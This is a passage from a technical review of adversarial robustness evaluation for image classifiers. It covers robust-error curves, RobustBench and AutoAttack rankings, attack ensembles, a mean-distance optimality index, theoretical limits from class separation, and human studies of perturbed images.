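Adversarial training gives the lowest error at 1/255, the third lowest at 4/255 and the highest of the four robust methods at 8/255. Four of the six pairs of robust networks change order at least once. All three thresholds are within the range that CIFAR-10 papers normally use, so an author could have reported any of these rankings without choosing an unusual ε.

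The provable network's curve is the flattest. Its error rises by 0.30 between 1/255 and 8/255, compared with 0.54 for the adversarially trained network.

These errors are lower bounds. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network errs on at least 92% of images. The provable network could be worse only if PGD had missed adversarial examples for more than 19% of images, which seems unlikely. At 1/255, the two networks' error rates differ by only five percentage points, so a stronger attack could more easily reverse their order.

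Risse and colleagues also compared networks under L2 distance. With the margin penalty and adversarial training combined, a network trained for L-infinity had a better curve in both norms than one trained for L2. The L2-trained network had a lower error than the network with the two-norm penalty at a typical L-infinity threshold of 2/255, but a higher error at a typical L2 threshold of 0.1.

### A bend at the training threshold

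For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing), Risse and colleagues plotted curves for networks trained to resist perturbations of up to 0.1. Both curves change slope at about 0.1, which the researchers suggest may be a sign of overfitting to the training threshold.

Adversarial training can produce such a bend because it penalises only errors within ε. Once an image's nearest adversarial example is just beyond ε, moving it farther away does not reduce the training loss.

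Suppose a network's distances are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, so half of the images have an adversarial example within 0.1. Further training moves the distances for those images to just above 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged. The robust error at 0.1 falls from 50% to zero, but at 0.11 it is 55% both before and after. The mean distance rises only from 0.1 to 0.125. A paper that tested only at 0.1 would report perfect robustness, while the full curve would show the error staying at zero up to 0.1 and then jumping to 50%.

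A bend means that the result at the training threshold is a poor guide to the results at slightly larger thresholds. Training can still have improved the network, as in this example, where the new network dominates the old one.

A bend in a curve measured by attack could also come from the attack. Tjeng and colleagues found that attacks missed adversarial examples just below the training ε, and such misses would make the curve's later rise look steeper. Risse and colleagues used PGD, so we can't tell from their plots whether a bend is real or caused by these misses. Exact distances for the same networks could show which it is.

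*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compares three Fashion-MNIST networks, one trained normally and two trained adversarially with perturbation sizes of 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. Under a 20-step PGD attack with several restarts, the network trained at 0.2 remained substantially robust at larger perturbations. The paper concludes that robustness at one perturbation size does not transfer to others.

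### Fifteen attacks on sixteen networks

Dong and colleagues used 15 attacks to measure curves for eight CIFAR-10 networks and eight ImageNet networks. They tested all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 random ImageNet images. For attacks with a fixed limit, they ran a binary search on each image.

The next table shows six of the CIFAR-10 networks under the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, and the basic iterative method, which takes many. For each attack, it gives the median distance and the accuracy at 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stable predictions near each image. The noise ensemble averages predictions over random noise, and the diverse ensemble combines networks trained to differ from one another.

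| Network | Clean accuracy | One step: median | One step: accuracy | Many steps: median | Many steps: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 0.005 | 21.6% | 0.002 | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 87.3% | 0.039 | 56.0% | 0.030 | 48.3% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 0.047 | 60.9% | 0.037 | 56.8% |
| Provable training | 66.3% | 0.017 | 36.6% | 0.016 | 34.3% |
| Noise ensemble | 86.1% | 0.020 | 29.0% | 0.018 | 23.5% |
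| Diverse ensemble | 94.1% | 0.037 | 56.0% | 0.008 | 12.2% |

Under the iterative attack, the two adversarially trained networks have by far the largest medians, at least 15 times the ordinary network's. PGD training has higher clean accuracy than TRADES, but Dong and colleagues found that TRADES was more accurate at ε = 0.05 and less accurate at 0.15. The two curves therefore cross at least twice, once below 8/255 and once between 0.05 and 0.15.

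The table implies that the curves for the noise ensemble and the provably trained network also cross. The noise ensemble has a slightly larger median (0.018 against 0.016), so it is more accurate at 0.016, but the provably trained network is 11 points more accurate at 8/255 (about 0.031).

The choice of attack matters even more for some networks. The diverse ensemble is about as robust as the PGD-trained network under the single-step attack, but the iterative attack reduces the ensemble's accuracy at 8/255 to 12.2%, and NATTACK, a black-box attack, reduces it to 2.4%. The noise ensemble's median distance is 0.018 under the iterative attack and 0.293 under NES, another black-box attack, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the ensemble's random predictions, which make those estimates unreliable.

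NATTACK also did slightly better than the iterative attack on TRADES, reducing its accuracy to 55.8% instead of 56.8%. Carlini and colleagues treat a black-box attack that beats a white-box one as a warning that the white-box attack is too weak. Some of the measured distances are therefore too large. The crossing at larger ε is less certain than the one below 8/255, because a larger ε gives the attack more space to search, but Dong and colleagues used the same number of steps at every ε.

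Dong and colleagues advised researchers to use curves as their main measure of robustness. Their follow-up benchmark, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), still plots curves and adds AutoAttack to the white-box attacks.

### RobustBench and its leaders

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the most widely used leaderboard, tests each network at a single L-infinity threshold, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. It evaluates every network with AutoAttack, which runs two versions of Auto-PGD, then a targeted version of Fast Adaptive Boundary, and then Square Attack, a black-box method. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier attacks found no adversarial example.

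The leaderboard excludes three kinds of networks that tend to defeat standard attacks without being more robust: those whose gradients are generally zero, those with random predictions, and those that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks have finished. One published defence that triggered this warning had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack measured 18.5%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced that to 7.4%.

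AutoAttack also gives lower robust accuracy than the iterative attack Dong and colleagues used. They measured 56.8% for TRADES, while RobustBench lists 53.08% with AutoAttack for a TRADES network with the same clean accuracy to one decimal place. Croce and colleagues criticised Dong and colleagues' benchmark for omitting some of the strongest attacks and defences.

As of April 2026, a large convolutional network, WideResNet-94-16, leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard with a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. It came from a 2024 study of scaling laws and used 300 million synthetic images in training. The entry that led in March 2021 has a robust accuracy of 66.56% and is now eleventh. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists the WideResNet-94-16 as first.

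MeanSparse is a step added to a finished network to suppress small variations in its internal features. It raises the leading network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%, and the modified network would rank first if AutoAttack were the only test. But a stronger attack, which replaces the step's unhelpful gradient with an approximation, lowers the figure to 73.10%, so the modified network ranks second. RobustBench shows the same pattern on CIFAR-100.

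| Network before the change | Before | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the apparent gain turns into a loss under the stronger attack. MeanSparse seems to have made the networks harder for AutoAttack to fool without making them more robust.

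*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks networks by AutoAttack alone, so it still gives 75.28% as the best CIFAR-10 result. The top ImageNet network in the same analysis has a clean accuracy of 78.80% and a robust accuracy of 62.12% at 4/255. It also uses MeanSparse, so its robust accuracy may be too high for the same reason.

Bunzel also found that robust networks have lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. RobustBench lists an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 with a clean accuracy of 94.78%, higher than the leader's, and a robust accuracy of 0.0% at 8/255.

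### The case for a fixed threshold

Croce and colleagues chose thresholds at which a perturbation should not change an image's true label. A large enough perturbation can turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another, and a network that still gives the same answer is then wrong. A score that includes such large distances may count these errors as robustness.

They also want to test networks at the threshold used in training, because a designer who trained a network for 8/255 has not claimed that it is robust at 30/255. Croce and colleagues list mismatched tests and excessively large perturbations among the faults of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC.

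A fixed threshold also simplifies the search. AutoAttack can stop as soon as it finds any adversarial example within 8/255, while a minimum-norm attack has to keep searching for a closer one. The evaluator can use the saved computation to test more images or run stronger attacks. Using the same threshold also makes results from different evaluations directly comparable.

The argument about true labels is a good reason to limit ε, but not to ignore smaller thresholds. A curve from 0 to 8/255 would stay within the same limit and show whether one network does better at every threshold. Testing only at the training threshold also measures a network where tuning to that threshold makes it look best. A single threshold also can't distinguish between networks that all have zero accuracy there, even if their distances to adversarial examples differ.

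### Attack ensembles for a whole curve

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues built a benchmark that measures whole curves instead of one point. They tested 30 defences, 20 on CIFAR-10 (labelled C1 to C20) and 10 on ImageNet (I1 to I10), using 1,000 images for each data set.

The attack pool for L-infinity distance contains Fast Minimum-Norm, a second minimum-norm attack, PDPGD, and a new minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD with two losses. The new version keeps Auto-PGD's steps but adjusts the limit ε for each image during the run, much as Fast Minimum-Norm does. Each attack can also start from five random points or target each of the nine most likely wrong labels. A single run takes up to 500 steps, or 1,000 queries, because each forward or backward pass counts as one query.

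Running everything on every network would be expensive, so they used a greedy algorithm to choose an ensemble:

1. The algorithm starts with no attacks.
2. It considers every way of giving one attack more queries, in multiples of 100.
3. For each option, it calculates the gain in the Attack Optimality Index, averaged over the networks, and divides it by the number of added queries.
4. It makes the change with the largest result and repeats until the budget runs out or no change helps.

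They recorded the ensemble at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble contains the smaller ones, so an evaluator can stop at 4,000 queries and resume later. For L-infinity, the smallest ensemble uses 800 queries for Fast Minimum-Norm and 3,200 for the new version of Auto-PGD. Only the largest includes PDPGD.

Scionis and colleagues chose the ensembles using 17 networks and tested them on the other 13. At 12,000 queries, the L-infinity ensemble scored at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 of the 13, with an average index of 99.57% against about 99.23%. AutoAttack does not produce distances, so they ran it at ten values of ε per network and joined the results with straight lines. Where an accuracy curve flattens as it falls, these lines lie above it, so this interpolation may make AutoAttack look slightly weaker than it is.

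At the standard thresholds, AutoAttack was slightly better than the ensemble. The ensemble matched or beat it on only 5 of the 13 networks, and the robust accuracy it measured was 0.2 points higher on average, so it missed a few more adversarial examples. AutoAttack used between 192 and 6,691 queries per image on these networks. For L-infinity distance, the ensemble takes more computation than AutoAttack, but it gives the whole curve.

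The benefit was larger for L2 distance, where the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack at the standard threshold on all 13 networks, even with 4,000 queries.

All the attacks in the pool use the network's gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the ensembles therefore do not properly test defences that mask their gradients.

### The Defense Optimality Index is a mean distance

To rank the networks without choosing an ε, Scionis and colleagues compare each one with an imaginary best network. Let d(x; f) be the distance that the ensemble finds for image x on network f, with zero for misclassified images. The best distance for that image is the largest one over all the networks in the pool:

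d*(x) = max over f of d(x; f)

The accuracy curve of these best distances is called the defence frontier. A network's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its accuracy curve divided by the area under the frontier, with both areas measured from 0 to the ε at which the frontier reaches zero.

No network's distance for an image exceeds d*(x), so every network's curve has also reached zero by that point. The areas are therefore complete, and by the area identity each one equals a mean distance:

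index of f = mean of d(x; f) / mean of d*(x)

The denominator is the same for every network, so the index always ranks networks by their mean distance.

For example, suppose three images have distances of 10, 4 and 7 under network A and 3, 9 and 6 under network B. The best distances are 10, 9 and 7, which add up to 26. A scores 21/26, or 0.81, and B scores 18/26, or 0.69. If a third network with a distance of 12 on every image joins the pool, the total rises to 36 and the scores fall to 0.58 and 0.50. The choice of pool affects the scores but not the ranking of the networks in it.

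The index therefore has the same strengths and weaknesses as the mean. It also includes perturbations of any size, even those large enough to change an image's true label. *Evaluating the Evaluators* objects to comparing areas between networks with different clean accuracy, and that objection applies here too because each misclassified image contributes a zero.

### Rankings that change with ε

Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank the networks at ten values of ε. Under L-infinity distance, all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two places in the ranking across the ten values. Under L2 distance, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places.

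Some of these changes in rank may mean little. At very large ε, most networks have an accuracy near zero, so a few images can move a network several places. With 1,000 images, each image accounts for 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Reversals in rank between accuracy at the standard threshold and the index are more informative, because the index uses the whole curve.

The next table gives four such pairs under L-infinity distance, measured with the largest ensemble. The standard threshold is 8/255 for the C networks and 4/255 for the I networks.

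| Pair | Robust accuracy at the standard threshold | Defense Optimality Index |
|---|---|---|
| C4 and C6 | 67.9% and 66.7% | 83.8 and 87.7 |
| C20 and C17 | 64.7% and 62.6% | 79.5 and 81.7 |
| I3 and I9 | 54.1% and 54.0% | 75.0 and 83.9 |
| I2 and I1 | 46.1% and 45.3% | 65.9 and 74.1 |

C4 is more accurate than C6 at 8/255, but C6's mean distance is 4.7% larger, so the two curves must cross.

On the full test set, RobustBench lists a clean accuracy of 92.16% and a robust accuracy of 67.73% at ε = 8/255 for the WideResNet-28-10 that appears to be C4. It lists 88.74% and 66.10% for the WideResNet-70-16 that appears to be C6. C4 therefore leads at both ε = 0 and ε = 8/255, and C6 almost certainly overtakes it at some larger ε.

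I3 and I9 differ by a single image at 4/255, so they would be effectively tied on a leaderboard that uses that threshold. I9's mean distance is 12% larger, but without the full curves it is unclear how much of that difference comes from perturbations below 4/255 and how much from larger ones, and therefore which network a user should prefer.

The results imply four more reversals of this kind, between C19 and C6, C18 and C1, I3 and I10, and I3 and I4. Scionis and colleagues plot the curves of I1 and I3, which cross beyond 4/255, and say this is the only L-infinity case they observed where the order flips beyond the standard threshold. That is hard to believe given their own figures for C4 and C6.

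The index can also separate networks that a fixed threshold cannot. C14, C15 and C16 all have a robust accuracy of 0.0% at 8/255, but their indices are 1.3, 10.3 and 13.5. C16's mean distance is therefore about ten times C14's.

### Rankings that change with the norm

Scionis and colleagues also computed the index for L0 distance (the number of changed coordinates or pixels), L1 and L2. Here are the ranks of five of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks.

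| Network | Norm used in training | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | L-infinity | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | L1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | L1, L2 and L-infinity | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C10 | L-infinity | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| C11 | L2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |

The best network under L-infinity ranks in the bottom half under every other norm. C10 and C11 use the same ResNet-18 design and come from the same paper, but C11, which was trained for L2, ranks higher than C10 in every norm except L-infinity. C9, which was trained on all three norms, is not among the leaders under L-infinity.

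The ImageNet rankings are more consistent across norms. The same five networks make up the top five under L0, L1 and L2, and I4 ranks first under all three and third under L-infinity.

The rankings hardly depend on the query budget. In six of the eight combinations of norm and data set, the order was the same at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. A different kind of attack could still change the order.

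### Rejecting a network early

Because the ensembles are nested, Scionis and colleagues propose a way to save computation. Suppose an evaluator has tested an established network A with 12,000 queries per image and wants to know whether a candidate B is better. The evaluator first tests B on the same images with 4,000 queries each. If B's accuracy curve is already below A's, the evaluator rejects B and saves the other 8,000 queries per image.

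More queries can only find closer adversarial examples, so B's accuracy curve can only fall. B's curve would therefore stay below A's measured curve if B were tested with the full ensemble. In their example, C9's curve after 4,000 queries is below C6's after 12,000 at every perturbation size, and they conclude that C9 is less robust.

That conclusion does not follow from the curves alone, because A's accuracy curve is also only an upper bound, and a stronger attack on A could push it below B's. The rule correctly predicts how the benchmark would rank the two networks after 12,000 queries each, but proving which one is more robust would require a verified bound for A.

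The MeanSparse results show how such a rule can fail. Suppose an evaluator had used the MeanSparse network, with an AutoAttack result of 75.28%, as the reference and the unmodified WideResNet-94-16, with 73.71%, as the candidate. The rule would have rejected the candidate at 8/255. The stronger attack then reduced the reference to 73.10%, below the candidate.

The conclusion is probably still right for C9 and C6. At 8/255, C9 has 36.0% accuracy after 4,000 queries and C6 has 66.7% after 12,000, so a better attack would have to fool C6 on another 31% of the images to reverse their order. The rule is much riskier when the curves are close or when the reference network may have masked gradients. In those cases, the evaluator should use some of the saved queries to run a different attack on the reference network.

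Scionis and colleagues also suggest comparing the areas under the two curves and rejecting B if its area is already much smaller. This has the same weakness, and it can also reject a network that is better at the thresholds that matter. For example, with C6 as the reference and C4 as the candidate, C4 has the smaller area but is more accurate at 8/255. Scionis and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to consider which thresholds matter most for their use.

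## How large an adversarial distance can and should be

A lower cumulative curve means a more robust network only up to a point, because a large enough perturbation changes what an image shows. Distances between images of different classes limit how robust any classifier can be, and human studies show that people may change how they label an image at distances much smaller than these.

### Robustness from ignoring the image

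A classifier that labels every image "cat" has an infinite adversarial distance because no perturbation changes its prediction, but it also keeps that label when someone replaces the cat with a truck. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses this case to introduce the "invariance-based adversarial example", a perturbed image whose true label has changed although the classifier's label has not.

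The constant classifier's low accuracy shows that it fails, so distances are only meaningful alongside accuracy. But an accurate classifier can have the same fault. Jacobsen and colleagues describe an MNIST classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Nearly all MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so the rounding hardly affects accuracy, and it removes most perturbations smaller than 0.5. It also removes any extra strokes drawn at a brightness of 0.49. Such strokes can make a 1 look like a 4 to a person, but the network still receives the same rounded image.

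### Half the distance between classes

Suppose that two images x and x′ belong to different classes and are at L-infinity distance D. The image halfway between them, whose pixels are the averages of theirs, is at distance D/2 from both. A classifier gives this image only one label, which must be wrong for x or for x′. If ρ is the distance to the nearest wrongly labelled image, the same argument at other points between the two images gives

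ρ(x) + ρ(x′) ≤ D

If two images from different classes are an L-infinity distance D apart, one can have an adversarial distance above D/2 only if the other's is below D/2. The closest such pair therefore limits the adversarial distance that all images can have at once to half the distance between that pair.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this separation for four data sets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes). The table gives the smallest distance between two training images of different classes, half that distance, and the smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class.

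| Data set | Usual ε | Training to training | Half of that | Test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Half the separation exceeds the usual threshold in every row, by a factor of 1.5 for SVHN and 3.4 for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, half the separation is 27 grey levels, compared with the usual threshold of 8. Many papers use a threshold of 0.3 for MNIST instead of 0.1, and 0.3 is much closer to the limit.

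Risse and colleagues measured the distances between classes in six data sets to show that what counts as a "small" perturbation depends on the data. The smallest distance was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.36 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. They conclude that robustness at 0.3 is a reasonable goal for MNIST but impossible for traffic signs. The limit for traffic signs is half of 0.07, or about nine grey levels, so even the common threshold of 8/255 is close to it.

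They also state that any CIFAR-10 classifier must trade accuracy against robustness once the threshold reaches about 0.25, where an adversary can turn one image into another. This figure is too high, because the conflict starts when an adversary can turn both images into the same image halfway between them. By their own measurement, that happens at about 0.135.

Risse and colleagues found larger separations than Yang and colleagues for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, probably because they used only 10,000 images from each dataset. Adding images to a sample can reduce the distance between the closest pair but never increase it. A measured separation is therefore an upper bound on the separation of all the images a network might be given.

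### A robust classifier exists, but training may not find it

Yang and colleagues also proved that if every two images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels all of them correctly under any perturbation smaller than r. This classifier gives each input the class of the nearest unperturbed image. After a perturbation smaller than r, an image is less than r from its original and therefore more than r from every image of another class. The theorem also includes perturbations of exactly r, but at that distance two classes can tie.

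They conclude that the loss of accuracy in robust training comes from the training methods and is not inevitable. However, the proof uses a classifier defined using every member of every class. The nearest equivalent for a finite sample is a classifier that gives a new image the class of the closest training image. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that this can fail even when the classes are well separated, because a new image may be far from all training images and closest to one from the wrong class.

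A neural network can also reach perfect robustness on separated training data. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) constructs such a network from units that compute L-infinity distances, but the number of units is proportional to the number of training images. The network in effect stores the data set, so the construction does not show that a network can learn to be robust on new images.

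### The lowest error any classifier can reach

The first conflict appears when ε is half the separation, but a single pair of close images causes only one unavoidable error. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) calculates the lowest robust error any classifier can reach at each ε for two equally common classes.

Two images from different classes conflict at ε if they are at most 2ε apart, because an adversary can then change both into the same image. Any classifier errs on at least one of them. If each class has k images and M is the largest number of conflicting pairs in which no image appears twice, then

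lowest robust error = M / 2k

A theorem about matchings guarantees that some classifier reaches this value. The same calculation can be written as an optimal transport problem, which finds the lowest-cost way to move one distribution onto another. Here it pairs every image of one class with an image of the other, at a cost of 0 if the two conflict and 1 otherwise.

For example, suppose that each image is one grey pixel. Three dark images have levels 20, 60 and 70, and three light ones have levels 90, 100 and 160.

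| ε | Conflicting pairs | M | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 15 | 3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 35 | 5 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 45 | 7 | 3 | 1/2 |

At ε = 15, the conflicting pairs are 60 with 90, 70 with 90, and 70 with 100. We can match 60 with 90 and 70 with 100, so at least two of the six images are vulnerable. A cut-off at level 80 achieves this minimum, since an adversary can push only the images at 70 and 90 across it. At ε = 35 there are more conflicts, but each involves the light image at 90 or the one at 100, so M is still 2.

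The best classifier at ε = 35 has its cut-off near 115, so it mislabels the images at 90 and 100 even without a perturbation. A classifier that is perfect at ε = 8 therefore cannot also be the best at ε = 35. The lowest possible error at each ε is a lower bound for all classifiers, but there may be no single classifier that reaches it at every ε.

Bhagoji and colleagues found the same dependence on ε for two normally distributed classes with means μ and −μ and a variance of 1 in every coordinate. An L-infinity adversary can cancel up to ε of each coordinate of μ, so the lowest error is

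Q( √( Σ max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0)² ) )

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Suppose that one coordinate of μ is 1 and 400 others are 0.1. The lowest error is about 1.3% at ε = 0 and 18% at ε = 0.1, where the adversary has made the 400 weak coordinates useless.

For real images, they used 2,000 training images from each of two classes. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the lowest error any classifier could achieve under L-infinity attack was almost always zero until ε reached 0.5, where an adversary can turn every image into the same grey. On CIFAR-10 it stayed at zero up to about 0.2, while existing defences had worked only up to 0.1. These results set a very weak limit on trained networks, because a classifier can reach the lowest error on a sample by memorising it, and a larger sample would contain more pairs of images from different classes that an adversary could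 make identical. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, also uses matchings to derive a bound for all classifiers.

### More than two classes

Counting pairs is not enough when there are three or more classes. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) extended the calculation by letting the classifier choose its label at random and solving a linear program for the best probabilities. If an adversary can turn several images from different classes into the same image, the probabilities of classifying them correctly add up to at most 1.

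Take three equally likely images, each from a different class. If an adversary can make any two of them identical but not all three, the classifier can be right half the time on each, and the lowest error is 1/2. If the adversary can make all three identical, the probabilities add up to at most 1 and the lowest error is 2/3. (The formulas that Dai and colleagues print for this example give the accuracy but call it the loss.)

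Only the second case can occur under L-infinity distance. The images within ε of x form a box, in which each pixel varies independently over an interval. If three intervals on a line overlap in pairs, they all share a point. This holds for each pixel separately, so if three images conflict in pairs, there is always an image within ε of all three. Under L2 distance the regions are round, and three of them can overlap in pairs without sharing a point.

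Dai and colleagues ran their experiments with L2 distance. On three CIFAR-10 classes with 1,000 training images each, a network trained with TRADES had an error of about 0.6 at a threshold where the lowest possible error was near zero. This gap was much larger than earlier work had found with two classes. Calculating the lowest possible error exactly was too slow for all ten classes, so they computed upper and lower bounds, which nearly agreed at small ε. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends such bounds to other ways of scoring errors.

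### Small changes that alter the true label

The bounds above assume that the original label is correct everywhere within ε, and they count conflicts only between images in the data set. But a data set contains only a tiny fraction of all recognisable images. The nearest MNIST training images of different classes are 0.737 apart, yet a person can often turn one digit into another with much smaller changes.

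*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines ε*(x) as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the true label of image x. If a network's adversarial distance at x is larger than ε*(x), the network must give x's label to some image that people would label differently. A perfect classifier would therefore have finite distances, and its cumulative curve would rise as ε passed the values of ε*(x). A network with a lower curve would look more robust only because it mislabels some images.

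Choosing a better single ε would not fix this, because perturbations of equal size can have very different effects. Tramèr and colleagues cite an earlier finding that an L-infinity change of 16/255 can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, while random noise of that size leaves it recognisable as a cat. They also prove that a distance measure which always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to classify any image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

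### The MNIST studies

Jacobsen and colleagues tested whether small changes to MNIST digits could alter the labels people give them. Their program took a test digit and searched for a similar training digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then moved every pixel of the test digit towards the other digit by at most 0.3. Forty people labelled a mixture of unmodified and perturbed digits. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 14 of the 100 L-infinity images and on the original label for 74. The published table gives a success rate of 21%, probably because it counts every image whose most common label was new.

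The ordinary network and all the L-infinity-trained networks in the study kept the old label on every successful image, so these results do not show that robust training made the problem worse. The 2019 study's evidence for that claim came from perturbations that changed only a few pixels.

Tramèr and colleagues, who include the same five researchers, added a larger limit of 0.4. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. They all gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unmodified digits. The table shows how often people gave the perturbed digits a new label, and how often two networks agreed with the new label.

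| Perturbed digits | New label from people | Ordinary network agrees | Network trained at 0.3 agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| Handmade, 0.3 | 26% | not reported | not reported |
| Automated, 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |
| Handmade, 0.4 | 88% | not reported | not reported |

The ordinary network now agrees with people more often than the robust one does at both limits. The samples are small, since 33% of the successful automated digits at 0.3 is only seven digits. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at thresholds from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people fell as the training threshold rose. Even networks trained at thresholds below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an ordinary one did.

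The clearest case is a network proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of MNIST test images under every perturbation up to 0.4. On the 100 automated digits at this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. It agreed with people on 12% of the handmade digits. People had kept the original label on the same percentages of these digits, 63% and 12%, so the network did no better than one that always gives the original label. The proof is correct, but the label it guarantees is wrong for many of these perturbed digits.

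Such a network can still have high test accuracy because MNIST digits are unusually uniform. For example, the number of bright pixels helps predict whether an MNIST digit is an 8, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the training digits, networks were harder to make robust at large ε, and their labels matched people's more often, though still less often than an ordinary network's did.

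### Human accuracy at the usual CIFAR-10 threshold

A perturbation of 0.3 or 0.4 is easy to see. The usual CIFAR-10 threshold of 8/255 is about a tenth as large, and benchmarks assume that perturbations within it never change the true label. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on the network that now leads RobustBench. The researchers collected the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that the network mislabelled under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, labelled the perturbed versions and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the originals.

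On average, the people labelled about 64% of the perturbed images correctly. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would have been 90.46%, compared with the network's 73.71%. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would have reached 85.31%.

Bartoldson and colleagues called a perturbed image valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, so the attack seems to have produced a recognisable picture of another class. The rest showed no clear object. Without the 727 images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

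The attack did not cause all the human errors. People's accuracy averaged 25% lower on perturbed images than on the originals. If this means percentage points, they also mislabelled about 11% of the originals, which accounts for about 3 of the 9.5 percentage points of human error on the full test set. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and the network had misclassified many of these even without perturbation.

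The estimate also depends on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that perturbations designed to fool robust networks fool people more easily than those designed to fool ordinary ones. Nobody optimised the perturbations to fool the human participants, so a search aimed at people might lower their accuracy further.

From hundreds of training runs, Bartoldson and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts robust accuracy from network size and the amount and quality of training data. The predicted accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited data and computation. This matches the human estimate, which suggests that invalid images may explain part of the plateau, but the human estimate comes from only three researchers, and the formula extrapolates far beyond the networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained. They estimate that reaching human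 performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while their best network used a little over 10²¹.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives further examples at 8/255, including a house that an attack made look like a road. It presents them as evidence against the benchmark assumption, but it shows only selected images and does not measure how common such examples are.

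### How far networks are from these limits

One reply is that perturbations that change an input's true label hardly matter yet, because most networks fail at much smaller distances. Tramèr and colleagues accept this for complex images, but they expect the same trade-off to appear there once networks become robust enough.

Recent CIFAR-10 results mostly support the reply. The best robust accuracy at 8/255 is still 73.71%, almost 17 percentage points below the human estimate, and removing the invalid images barely changes the gap. The July 2026 snapshot of RobustBench that Bunzel analysed contains 98 CIFAR-10 networks for this threshold, none published after 2024. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten networks from the leaderboard, with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%. All of these networks fail on many images that people can still recognise, at a threshold less than a third of the 27/255 limit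 from class separation.

The reply fails for MNIST, where the network with the 87% guarantee was already robust to perturbations that change the digit. It is also incomplete for CIFAR-10. The study by Bartoldson and colleagues used AutoAttack, which searches for images on which the network changes its label, so it could not find images on which people change their label and the network does not. A network can be too insensitive on some images even if it is too sensitive on most.

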